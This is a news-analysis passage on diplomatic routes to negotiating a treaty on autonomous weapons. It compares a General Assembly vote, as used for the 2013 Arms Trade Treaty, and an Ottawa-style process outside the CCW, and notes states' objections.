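The General Assembly offers a way around the veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and a few days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. The 163 votes for negotiations on autonomous weapons suggest a similar attempt could succeed, though some states that voted for talks in the CCW would not support talks elsewhere. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them to another forum, and South Korea said the major states needed to take part.

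Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as they did over landmines in Ottawa. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that governments should be prepared to consider a process outside the present framework, according to Cyprus Mail. Singapore's delegate raised the main objection, that a treaty without the states that develop and operate these weapons would hardly be effective. Such a treaty could still bind smaller countries that have not yet bought the weapons, and make it harder for members to help allies use them. The CCW's new mandate does not forbid members from starting talks elsewhere before 2028.
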